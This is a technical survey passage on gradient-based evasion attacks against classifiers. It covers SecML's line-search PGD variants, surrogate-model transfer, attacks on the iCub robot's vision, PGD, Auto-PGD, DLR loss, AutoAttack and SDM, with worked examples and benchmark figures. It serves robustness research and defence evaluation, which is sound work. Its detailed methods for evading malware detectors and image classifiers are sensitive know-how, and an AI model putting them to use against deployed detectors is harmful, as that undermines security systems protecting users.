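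The fixed-step solver does better here only because a step of 0.1 happens to suit the problem. It would need 700 gradients with a step of 0.001 and would overshoot with a step of 5. Line search is a good choice when gradients take much more computation than function evaluations, or when a suitable step is unknown. Melis and colleagues say that line search is meant to reduce the number of gradient evaluations, but they report no timings.

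Many optimisers accept a step without finding the best point on the line. *Adaptive Backtracking For Faster Optimization* (2024) describes the Armijo condition, which accepts a step if it lowers the objective enough, and the Wolfe conditions, which also rule out steps that are too short. Rules like these usually need fewer evaluations per step than SecML's more thorough search, which makes sense if finding each new direction takes a lot of computation. SecML's search can still miss the best point when the objective has several dips along the line, because the doubling stops at the first trial point where the objective is rising.

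Line search also helps with the flat regions that stalled the 2013 attack on neural networks, where a single step could change g so little that the attack stopped. PGD-LS applies its stopping test only after a whole line search, and the doubling continues as long as the objective does not rise. One search can therefore cross a flat region if the budget is large enough and the direction stays useful. If rounding has reduced the gradient to exactly zero, the solver has no direction to search and stops immediately.

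### Greedy coordinate descent

Changing one feature at a time is called coordinate descent. The ℓ1 rule in line 3 is its greedy form, the Gauss–Southwell rule, which picks the coordinate with the largest absolute slope. That coordinate also gives the steepest direction for an ℓ1 budget. Each ordinary step changes one feature, so ten such steps change at most ten, which keeps the attack sparse.

The greedy rule needs the whole gradient to choose one coordinate. A neural network's backward pass computes all the slopes at once, so finding the steepest one takes little extra computation. In many other applications of coordinate descent, computing the whole gradient for each update would be wasteful, and a solver would take the coordinates in turn or at random.

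A feature with a gentler slope can lower the objective more than the steepest feature if its curvature is low enough. If feature i has slope c_i and constant curvature L_i, an exact line search along it lowers the objective by c_i²/(2L_i), provided the constraints do not interfere.

Once the attacker has used up the budget, raising one feature requires undoing part of the change to another. A step along a single coordinate cannot do both, so the solver needs the surface direction in line 4.

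### A worked example with two features

Take a detector with the score

g(x) = (x1 − 1)² + 0.5(x2 − 1.5)² − 0.8,

and start from (0, 0), where g is 1.325 and the label is malicious. The gradient is (2(x1 − 1), x2 − 1.5). With an ℓ1 budget of 1.5 and an exact line search, the solver takes three steps.

| Step | Gradient before the step | New point | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x1 | (−2, −1.5) | (1, 0) | 0.325 |
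| Raise x2 until the budget runs out | (0, −1.5) | (1, 0.5) | −0.3 |
| Lower x1 and raise x2 equally | (0, −1) | (2/3, 5/6) | −0.467 |

The input evades the detector after the second step, but a maximum-confidence attack continues to the lowest score it can reach. For the third step, the solver first raises x2 by η, which exceeds the budget. Projection then subtracts η/2 from each feature, so the net change from the current point is a decrease of η/2 in x1 and an increase of η/2 in x2. Along this direction, the line search minimises t² + 0.5(t − 1)² − 0.8, where t is the amount moved from x1 to x2, and finds the minimum at t = 1/3.

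At (2/3, 5/6) both slopes are −2/3, so moving a little of the budget from one feature to the other no longer lowers g, and the solver stops. Because this g is convex, the point is the global minimum within the budget.

The greedy rule can miss the step that lowers g most. Its first step here lowers g by 1, whereas raising x2 to 1.5 would have lowered it by 1.125. A single move along the surface from (0, 1.5) would then have reached (2/3, 5/6), saving one step.

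With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the solver changes both features at once. Dividing the negative gradient at the start by its length, 2.5, gives the descent direction (0.8, 0.6). Along this line g would keep falling for a distance of about 1.52, but the budget ends the step at (0.8, 0.6), where g is −0.355. The best point on the boundary circle is about (0.665, 0.747), where g is −0.404, and the solver has to move along the circle to reach it.

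A coarse grid changes the result. With η = 0.5, the ℓ1 run also passes through (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), but it can then move only 0.5 along the surface. It ends at (0.5, 1) with g = −0.425, slightly above the −0.467 reached by the exact search.

### Problems on the surface of the budget

The surface step works well with two changed features but can fail with three or more. Under ℓ1, the code replaces each component of the surface direction with its sign. If the attacker has changed two features and wants to raise a third, each of the first two falls by one unit for every unit the third rises.

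Suppose one more unit of change would lower the objective by 2 in either of the first two features and by 3 in the third. The surface step gains 3 from the third feature and loses 4 from the other two, so the line search rejects it and the solver stops. But moving a small amount of change from the first feature to the third would lower the objective. The projected direction without the signs would also lower it, by taking 1/3 of a unit from each of the first two features and adding 2/3 to the third, for a net gain of 2/3.

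The defect does no harm on a linear detector with an ℓ1 budget, because the greedy steps have already used the budget optimally. On a nonlinear detector, it can make the measured robust accuracy higher than it would be with a better solver.

Under ℓ2 the direction is correct, but the surface is curved, so a straight line soon leaves the budget, and PGD-LS rejects any trial point outside it. In the worked example, the first move after (0.8, 0.6) covers less than 0.01 of an arc about 0.2 long, and the solver needs many gradients to cover the rest.

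### The exponential variant

In July 2020 SecML added a second version, PGD-Exp. Biggio's *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.c_optimizer_pgd_exp* rescales the surface direction to length 1 before the search. The new line search, also by Biggio, projects every trial point onto the box and then onto the budget, so it can follow a curved surface. It always doubles the step ten times, does no bisection and keeps the best trial. With the default first step, this takes 11 evaluations per gradient, compared with up to 39 in the earlier example.

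The drawback is a coarser choice of step length. From (0.8, 0.6) in the worked example, with η = 0.001, the ideal distance along the tangent is about 0.203. The exponential search tries 0.128 and 0.256 but nothing in between. It picks 0.256 and lands near (0.626, 0.780). This step uses one gradient and lowers g from −0.355 to −0.401, close to the optimum of −0.404.

The longest trial step is 1,024 times the first one. If η is 0.001 and the features run from 0 to 255, the search will need many iterations to cross the range unless the attacker sets a longer first step. PGD-Exp has an additional stopping test. After 20 iterations, it compares the average objective over the last ten with the average over the ten before, and stops if they are almost equal.

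In *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.c_attack_evasion_pgd_exp*, Biggio calls this line search faster than the one in PGD-LS. The evaluation counts support that for a single search, but which variant reaches a given objective sooner depends on the problem. Bisection suits a long straight descent with a well-defined minimum, and projection suits an ℓ2 attack that spends most of its time on the surface of the budget. Both variants keep the signs in the ℓ1 surface direction, so PGD-Exp can stop early for the same reason as PGD-LS.

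### Whole-number features

For keyword counts, the attacker starts from whole numbers and sets η to 1. The ℓ1 solver then picks the steepest feature, and the line search tries adding 1, 2, 4 or 8 copies before narrowing the range. The 2013 attack added one copy per step and recomputed the gradient each time. With binary features, the search can't go past one unit, so each new feature requires one gradient and two evaluations.

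The slope test evaluates the detector a tenth of a unit further on, for instance at 4.1 copies of a keyword. No real file has such a count, but the attacker only needs the model's formula to accept it as input.

The surface step is of little use for 0/1 features. If the attacker has already switched on 30 features under a budget of 30, the signed direction switches off all 30 to switch on one new feature. The line search will almost always reject this step, so the attack effectively ends when the budget runs out.

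SecML 0.9 had a separate setting for discrete (whole-number) problems. It limited each step to one feature, whatever the budget, and did not allow ℓ2 budgets. The developers removed this setting in April 2021. In version 0.15, the number types of the input and of η determine the grid, and steps are limited to one feature only under an ℓ1 budget.

The newer version therefore accepts whole-number problems with an ℓ2 budget, but it handles them poorly. A step along all features rarely ends on whole numbers, and the code drops the fractions after evaluating the objective. In the worked example with η = 1, the step to (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0, 0), but the solver records g = −0.355 when the true value at (0, 0) is 1.325. After such an attack, it is safer to evaluate the objective again at the returned point.

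When several features tied for the steepest slope, version 0.9 changed all of them at once. This is harmless on a linear detector with continuous features, because any split of the budget among them is equally good. But on a whole-number grid with one unit of budget left, it requires at least two units and exceeds the budget. The April 2021 release fixed this by picking a single feature.

If the two ends of the line search's final interval have exactly the same objective value, the code returns the starting point, even when both ends are better. For example, with the objective (x − 1.5)², a starting point of x = 0 and η = 1, the search ends with the candidates 1 and 2. Both have a value of 0.25, but the code returns 0, where the value is 2.25. The solver then detects no change and stops. Exact ties are rare with continuous features but more likely on a coarse grid.

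### The second start

A line search improves each step but cannot get the solver out of a local minimum, so Demontis and colleagues start it a second time from a random point of the opposite class. Biggio writes in the documentation for PGD-Exp that this kind of second start replaces the 2013 mimicry term. Both draw the attack towards legitimate samples, but the second start leaves the objective unchanged and needs no weight λ or width h.

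The earlier one-feature RBF machine shows the effect. The input starts at 0, with a support vector of its own class at 1 and one of the other class at 2. With γ = 1 and a budget of 1.6, plain descent moves left to −1.6, where the score is about 0.001, still positive, so the attack fails. Projecting the other class's point onto the budget gives 1.6, where the score is −0.15, so the second run starts at a point that already evades the classifier.

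SecML chooses the second starting point differently, by searching the surrogate's training data for the point with the lowest objective (Biggio, Demontis and Melis, *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.c_attack_evasion_pgd_ls*). It projects this point onto the budget and runs the solver again only if the projected point is better than the current solution. It then keeps the better of the two results. Since July 2020, users have been able to supply any dataset to search.

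The test saves time because many second runs would not improve the result. However, it also discards starting points that look worse at first but would lead to a deeper minimum after some descent. SecML's choice of point depends only on the class, so all inputs of one class share the same point, and repeating the choice gives that point again. A random choice gives more variety and lets repeated runs try new starting points.

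The test has two weaknesses. In the newer code, Biggio, Demontis and Melis project the point onto the budget but not onto the box before they compare objectives. If feature values can only increase, the projected point may lower some of them, so the comparison may involve an input the attacker could never produce. The solver enforces the box once the second run begins, but it may then start from a worse point. The second weakness, which a comment in the code marks as unfixed, is that the projected point does not lie on the grid. This matters for whole-number features.

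### Simpler surrogates

Demontis and colleagues used the line-search solver in a large study of attacks through surrogate models. They maximised a loss, which for two classes amounts to minimising the true class's score. They allowed at most 20 steps per line search and 1,000 iterations in total, but the solver typically converged after about 100 iterations.

In one experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9. They attacked 1,000 test images under ℓ2 budgets of up to 5 and repeated the whole procedure ten times. For each learning algorithm, they trained a complex model and a simpler, more strongly regularised one. The linear support vector machines, for example, used C = 100 for the complex model and C = 0.01 for the simpler one.

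For every learning algorithm, the simpler surrogate produced attacks that fooled other models significantly more often, even when the surrogates had only 20% of their training data. An attacker with no access to the target's predictions could therefore do well with a small dataset and a simple model.

Demontis and colleagues explain this by the shape of the objective, which is more irregular for a complex surrogate and has local minima close to the starting point. Many of these minima come from the particular training set and disappear in another model. To test this, they retrained the surrogates on ten different training sets and measured how much the loss at a given point varied. Surrogates whose loss varied more produced attacks that transferred less well.

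This supports the claim that simpler surrogates have smoother objectives. The claim that the solver also finds better optima on them is more of an inference, since success against another model does not measure distance from the true optimum. The study's poisoning experiments, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, provide some more direct evidence. An attack computed on a surrogate sometimes did more damage than one computed on the target itself, which suggests that the direct attack had got stuck in a poor local optimum.

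Smoothness is only part of the explanation. The surrogate's gradient also has to point in a similar direction to the target's. For a small ℓ2 step, the increase in the target's loss is

ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂ · cos θ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is 0.6, the surrogate attack achieves 60% of what a fully informed attacker could with the same step. Simpler surrogates had better-aligned gradients on average.

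Simpler models were also harder to attack directly. In experiments by Demontis and colleagues, the simpler version of each model had smaller gradients and made fewer errors at a given budget. Nonlinear models also tended to resist attacks better than linear ones, though this comparison is less certain because local minima can hinder an attack on a nonlinear model but not on a linear one.

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no gradient to follow, so the study attacked them only through surrogate models. Small ℓ2 changes were often enough to evade them. One tree node checked whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A dense attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this in most trees. In the study's Android experiments, the sparse ℓ1 attack changed few features and was much less effective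 against the forests.

### Several classes: the iCub robot

The same kind of attack works with more than two classes. *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) tests it on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that a human teaches to recognise objects. A network trained on the ImageNet photo collection turns each camera image of 128 × 128 colour pixels into 4,096 features. A separate classifier, which takes little computation to retrain, then computes a score for each object. The chain rule combines the classifier's gradient with the network's to give the gradient with respect to the pixels.

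Melis and colleagues ran attacks that accept any wrong label and attacks that aim for a particular one, using the multi-class objectives given earlier and ℓ2 budgets. They tested both on 28 objects (four each of seven kinds, such as cups and plates) and on a smaller set with one object of each kind. For the 28-object set, they used 2,800 images for training and 2,800 for testing.

Accuracy fell at a similar rate for linear and RBF support vector machines as the budget grew. Changes that a person could barely see made the robot's classifier misclassify a bottle of detergent as a cup. Melis and colleagues also used the box constraint to confine the changes to the detergent's label, as if the attacker had put a sticker on it, which made them easier to spot. SecML's developers later did the same with an ordinary photograph of a racing car, altering only the licence plate so that a network would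 classify the image as a tiger.

As a defence, Melis and colleagues let an RBF machine reject any image for which no class had a positive score. This made accuracy fall more slowly in most cases. With small budgets it even rose, probably because slightly altered images landed far from all training data and the machine rejected them. Larger changes moved the images close to another class's training examples, where rejection no longer helped.

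The printed objective ignores rejection, so an attack designed to avoid rejection might have done better. In SecML's version, if the classifier rejects the current input, the attack minimises the reject option's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes, which pushes the input away from rejection and towards a wrong class.

The network was the weaker component. Melis and colleagues changed images by an ℓ2 distance of 10 and measured how far the 4,096 features moved. Random changes moved them by 0.022 on average, while adversarial changes moved them by 2.386, more than 100 times as far, and changing only the classifier on top cannot remove that sensitivity.

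The 2017 paper prints its algorithm with a fixed step size, and SecML's version uses line search. With several classes this is not always an improvement. In an attack on one particular label, the objective is the best score among the other classes minus the target's score. Suppose that two other classes tie for the best score, and that the objective near the current point (0, 0) is the larger of

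u = −2x1 + x2 and v = x1 − 2x2.

Following the gradient of u gives a step in the direction (2, −1), which lowers u but raises v by 4. A line search finds no improvement at any step length and stops. Under ℓ1, raising x1 alone also fails because it raises v. A solver with a fixed step still moves by (2, −1), then follows the gradient of v and moves by (−1, 2), ending at (1, 1), where both u and v are −1.

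Such ties are not rare, because a line search that lowers the leading rival's score often ends exactly where another rival's score equals it. An attack that accepts any wrong label does not have this problem, because raising either tied rival's score lowers the objective. SecML-Torch, a later library for neural networks, includes projected gradient descent among its attacks, and its introductory example uses 100 steps with a fixed step size of 0.01.

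## Step-size rules for dense attacks on image classifiers: PGD and Auto-PGD

Attacks on deep image classifiers rarely use line search, because every trial point takes another forward pass through the network. Most attacks fix the step length in advance, and some shorten it using a rule that needs no extra passes. Researchers usually test these attacks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Adjacent colour levels in an image file differ by 1/255, so the attacker can change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 levels.

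These attacks maximise a loss L instead of minimising the objective J, so their steps follow the gradient of L. Unless stated otherwise, L is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the true class y.

### From one signed step to many

The simplest rule spends the whole budget at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

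x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

This is the steepest ℓ∞ step, and it takes only two queries. Its effect on a linear score grows with the number of features, even though no feature changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised a linear model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% when classifying handwritten 3s and 7s. It also fooled a neural network on 89.4% of test digits. Training a network on FGSM inputs reduced that figure to 17.9%, but partly because the attack was weak. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that networks trained this way at large budgets had no robustness to multi-step attacks.

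Their own attack repeats a shorter signed step and projects the result back into the budget:

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L)).

Here α is a fixed step length and Π is the projection. Researchers usually call this attack PGD, for projected gradient descent, although it performs gradient ascent on the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on PGD inputs. Accuracy was 87.3% without an attack and 56.1% under FGSM. PGD reduced it to 50.0% after 7 steps of 2/255 and to 45.8% after 20.

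The loss levelled off after a few steps, and runs from different random starting points ended at similar values. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher losses.

### Steps that are too long or too short

Suppose the loss is highest when one colour value is 5 levels above the original. The attack starts at the original value and can change it by at most 8 levels.

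- With a step of 0.1, the value has moved only 2 levels after 20 iterations.
- With a step of 2, it goes to 2, 4 and 6, then alternates between 4 and 6 without reaching 5.
- With a step of 16, it jumps to 8, then to −8, then back to 8.

Using only the sign of the gradient discards its size, so the steps do not shrink near the best point. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that this can prevent convergence even for convex objectives.

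The best step length also depends on the model. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked 43 networks that other researchers had defended against ℓ∞ changes. The table shows the accuracy of four of the CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255, after 100 iterations from each of five starting points. The last column shows the results for Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's own attack.

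| Defence | No attack | PGD, step 0.8/255 | PGD, step 2/255 | PGD, step 16/255 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on PGD inputs | 87.14% | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| "Free" adversarial training | 86.11% | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.16% | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |

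The longest step was the worst choice on the first two networks but the best on the other two, by more than 9 percentage points. A step of 16/255 can cross the whole allowed range, so it moves every value with a non-zero slope to one of its limits. Croce and Hein call this an informed random search, and suggest that it works on the last two networks because their defences have distorted the loss surface so much that ordinary ascent fails.

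One practical advantage of fixed steps is that they make it possible to detect when a PGD run can make no further progress. Each step depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to a point it has already visited will repeat the same loop forever, though a run from another starting point might still succeed. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* ends a run when it detects such a loop, which reduces the number of iterations by up to 96% without changing the measured robust accuracy. It also ends a run as soon as the image is misclassified, which several popular attack libraries fail to do. On an undefended ImageNet network with a budget of 4/255, the median successful attack needed only three steps.

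### How Auto-PGD shortens its steps

Auto-PGD starts with long steps to explore the allowed region and shortens them when progress slows. The user chooses only the number of iterations. The first step length is η = 2ε, or 16/255 for the usual budget. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step,

z = Π(x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k))),

and then adds momentum, a share of the previous move:

x_(k+1) = Π(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_(k−1))).

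In the one-value example, the first step goes from 0 to 8. Plain PGD would then jump to −8. Auto-PGD instead moves by 0.75 × (−16) + 0.25 × 8 = −10, which takes it to −2, and then moves to 3. Momentum therefore lets the attack reach points between the limits even while its steps are very long.

The attack reviews its progress at checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

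1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects loops that the first can miss. Suppose the loss repeatedly climbs from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, then drops back to 1. Three of every four steps raise the loss, so the first condition may never apply, even though the loss never exceeds 4.

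After halving the step, Auto-PGD returns to the best point found so far, so the shorter steps search around it. If it halves the step at every checkpoint, the step falls from 16/255 to 0.5/255 by iteration 80. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a cosine schedule that instead lowers the step from 2ε to 0 regardless of the attack's progress.

### Does the adaptive step help?

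With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat all six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 networks. The six versions used the three step lengths in the table, each with and without momentum. This is a demanding comparison because Auto-PGD has to beat whichever version works best on each network. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best single version, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. The adaptive rule therefore gains less than a percentage point on average over a sensible fixed step, but it protects the user from choosing a bad step size.

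Later results conflict on even this gain. *Stop Walking in Circles!* reports that Auto-PGD often does no better than fixed-step PGD and sometimes does worse. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, found that Auto-PGD fooled a defended CIFAR-10 network on 0.73% of images where PGD failed, while PGD succeeded where Auto-PGD failed on less than 0.03%. Both attacks had 500 iterations, but Auto-PGD divided them among ten starting points and PGD used them in one run, so some of the difference may come from the extra starts.

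Liu and colleagues also found Auto-PGD weak with a total of 20 iterations or fewer across all starts. They used five starts, so each run had only two to four iterations, too few for the step-size rule to work. Croce and Hein tested single runs of 25 to 1,000 iterations, and Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than fixed-step PGD with momentum at every length.

### Frank–Wolfe steps

Frank–Wolfe methods shorten their steps on a timetable and need no projection. Each iteration finds the point v within the budget that most improves the linearised objective, then moves the perturbation δ part of the way towards it:

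δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv.

Any mixture of δ and v satisfies the budget because both of them do. Under ℓ∞, v is ε · sign(∇L), which is the FGSM change. The standard schedule is γ = 2/(k + 2), with k counting from 0, so the first step is FGSM and later steps get shorter. In the one-value example, δ takes the values 8, −2.7, 2.7, 4.8 and 5.9, and keeps swinging around 5 by shrinking amounts.

*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compared Frank–Wolfe methods with PGD on undefended models, but only under ℓ1 budgets. On a CIFAR-10 network with 94.37% accuracy, ten iterations with an ℓ1 budget of 64/255 reduced accuracy to 94.19% with PGD and 92.08% with Frank–Wolfe. PGD changed about 2,957 of the 3,072 input values on average, while Frank–Wolfe changed fewer than three. A small ℓ1 budget has little effect when spread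 over so many values, so the 2.11-point gap probably comes more from the difference in step direction than from Frank–Wolfe's lack of projection.

On a vision transformer, a larger network, the gap after five iterations was only 0.07 points. The ten-iteration Frank–Wolfe accuracies for that model are identical to those for the smaller network, apparently because of a copying error. None of these results shows whether Frank–Wolfe would beat PGD in a dense attack. Projection under ℓ∞ is just clipping, so avoiding it would save very little time.

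### Line search or a schedule?

A run of Auto-PGD with 100 iterations takes about 200 queries. The halving rule adds none, because each forward pass already gives the loss. In the earlier example, SecML's line search took up to 41 queries for one direction, so 200 queries would cover only about five directions at that rate. The exponential variant takes about 13 queries per direction, so 200 would cover about 15. On a deep network, the best direction can change after a short move, so computing a new gradient is often more useful than finding the ideal distance along one line.

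*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) adapts the conjugate gradient method, which normally uses line search. It uses Auto-PGD's halving rule instead because the forward passes needed for line search take too long. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) keeps the same rule.

In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) compared line search with fixed-step PGD on handwritten digits. Their line search started with a long step and halved it until the loss rose enough. It reduced a defended network's accuracy to 86.09%, compared with 87.33% for ten steps of PGD. On a second network, which they had trained against the line-search attack, accuracy was 88.00% under line search and 88.71% under PGD.

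Line search was 0.7 to 1.2 points stronger than PGD, but it used extra forward passes, and Xiong and Hsieh did not give PGD more steps to compensate. They considered line search impractical for training because of this added computation. A fair test would give both methods the same number of queries and include Auto-PGD. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also uses a line search, over steps of 4/255 to 6/255 in the first 15 iterations, but it adds momentum too, so its results don't isolate the effect of the search.

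### Why the choice of loss matters

No step rule can help if the computed gradient is zero. Write z_i for the network's score for class i, known as a logit. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. When the network is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and the whole gradient almost vanishes.

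A defender can cause this without changing any label, by multiplying all the logits by a large constant. In the earlier image of a cup, the scores of 5 for "cup", 3 for "bowl" and 1 for "vase" give "cup" a probability of about 87%. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives 500, 300 and 100, and the probability of "bowl" falls to about e^(−200), or 10^(−87). Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so every slope becomes zero and PGD cannot move. A sigmoid output can cause the same rounding problem.

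Croce and Hein found a defended CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% accuracy without an attack and 78.94% under PGD with cross-entropy, whatever the step length. Dividing the network's logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective. Maximising −J instead of cross-entropy also made PGD far more effective. This loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the true class's score, and it contains no exponentials. With a step of ε/4, it reduced accuracy to 40.28%.

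A second weakness of cross-entropy is that it depends only on the probability of the true class, so it can be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two altered versions of one image. In the first, the true class has a probability of 30% and the best rival 20%, so the attack fails. In the second, the true class has 35% and the best rival 57%, so the attack succeeds. The loss is 1.196 for the first version and 1.057 for the second, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy would favor the first.

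Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cup, it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 or adding the same number to each leaves it unchanged. It becomes positive when the label is wrong. One drawback is that an attack can also raise it by lowering the third score. If "vase" falls from 1 to −1, the ratio improves to −0.33, although "bowl" is no closer to winning.

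The next table gives average robust accuracy over the 43 networks.

| Loss | Best fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| −J | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered the average by 4 to 5.5 points, while changing the step rule lowered it by 1 to 2. But more than half of Auto-PGD's gain from switching to −J came from two networks on which cross-entropy failed almost completely. On most of the others, the losses gave results within a few points of each other.

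### AutoAttack

Because each attack fails on some models, Croce and Hein combined four into an ensemble called AutoAttack, with all settings fixed in advance:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD with a version of DLR that aims for a particular wrong class, run once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, a minimum-distance attack that follows gradients towards the decision boundary, also run for nine classes.
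- Square Attack, a random search that uses scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The two versions of Auto-PGD take about 200 and 1,800 queries on such an image.

When one attack in the ensemble fails, another can succeed. On one network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while the targeted DLR version reduced it to zero. Another network had a discontinuous output, which made gradients unreliable. FAB had no effect on it, but Square Attack reduced its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. The targeted DLR version was the most dependable of the four attacks, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best.

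In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of the original evaluation, which had used 180 restarts. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

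The ensemble is still a common standard for evaluating defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a defence paper from September 2026, relies on it and on RobustBench, an online benchmark of defended models. Its main drawback is running time. Liu and colleagues needed 111.92 hours on a single graphics processor to run it on one ImageNet transformer. *Stop Walking in Circles!* finds that fixed-step PGD usually comes within 1 point of the ensemble on ImageNet, and suggests running PGD first so that slower attacks run only on the images that survive.

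### SDM: new losses with a fixed step

Liu and colleagues kept PGD's fixed step of 2/255 and changed the loss during the attack. Their method, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), works in stages, each starting where the last one ended. The first stage simply lowers the probability of the true class. The second raises p_r − p_y, where p_r is the probability of the best rival. While the label is still correct, each later stage n maximises

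−(p_y − p_r) / (p_r − p_(n)),

where p_(n) is the nth-highest probability. Lowering p_(n) improves this ratio and frees probability for the best rival. A run of 100 iterations has two cycles of five stages, with ten steps in each stage.

The next table shows their success rates converted into robust accuracy for four versions of a CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8/255. One version had standard training on PGD inputs, and the other three used later variants of that training called MART, HAT and LOAT. The "Score difference" attack uses Carlini and Wagner's loss, and Liu and colleagues confined it to the same budget.

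| Attack | Standard | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.45% | 51.53% | 53.09% | 54.90% |
| Score difference | 43.72% | 46.30% | 49.37% | 50.72% |
| Auto-PGD | 42.72% | 50.63% | 52.34% | 54.04% |
| SDM | 41.21% | 45.57% | 47.08% | 48.96% |
| AutoAttack | 41.30% | 44.90% | 46.76% | 48.61% |

SDM left accuracy 1.5 to 5.3 points lower than Auto-PGD did, and 0.7 to 2.5 points lower than the score-difference attack did. Much of the gap with Auto-PGD comes from the choice of loss, since the score-difference attack also lowered accuracy more than Auto-PGD did on three of the four networks. Liu and colleagues give no separate results for Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, which would have been SDM's closest rival.

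AutoAttack was slightly stronger on three of the four networks, but SDM used 15–20% as much computation. On the ImageNet transformer, SDM took 3.12 hours and reduced accuracy to 29.69%, compared with 29.48% for AutoAttack.

In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, Auto-PGD is stronger than SDM at budgets of 16/255 and above, although they describe SDM as the strongest attack at every budget they tried. At 16/255, accuracy was 7.07% under Auto-PGD and 7.37% under SDM. Liu and colleagues also chose the number of cycles and stages using some of the defended networks on which they then compared the attacks, but these settings made almost no difference in runs of 50 iterations.

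Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy on the four networks by a further 0.25 to 0.54 points, so the standard ensemble had missed some successful perturbations.

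## Sparse attacks on image classifiers: from one value at a time to σ-zero

Under an ℓ1 budget, the steepest step moves only the value with the largest slope. This worked well on PDF detectors with about 100 keyword counts. Changing one value per gradient computation is slow on images, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528.

A common ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so each can change by at most 1, and an attack that changes one value per step needs at least 12 steps to use the full budget. With a step length of 0.1 it needs 120 steps, but researchers often allow only 100.

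### The saliency-map attack

One early sparse attack on deep networks was also greedy. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). It aims for a particular wrong class t. For each value i, it computes α_i, the slope of the score for t, and β_i, the sum of the slopes of all the other scores. To make t more likely by raising a value, the attacker needs a positive α_i and a negative β_i. Among the values that meet both conditions, JSMA picks the one with the largest α_i·|β_i|.

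Suppose three values have slopes (α, β) of (3, −1), (2, −2) and (4, 1). The third raises the target's score fastest but fails the second test, because it also raises the other scores. The products for the first two are 3 and 4, so JSMA picks the second value. It moves that value to its limit, removes it from the search and recomputes the slopes.

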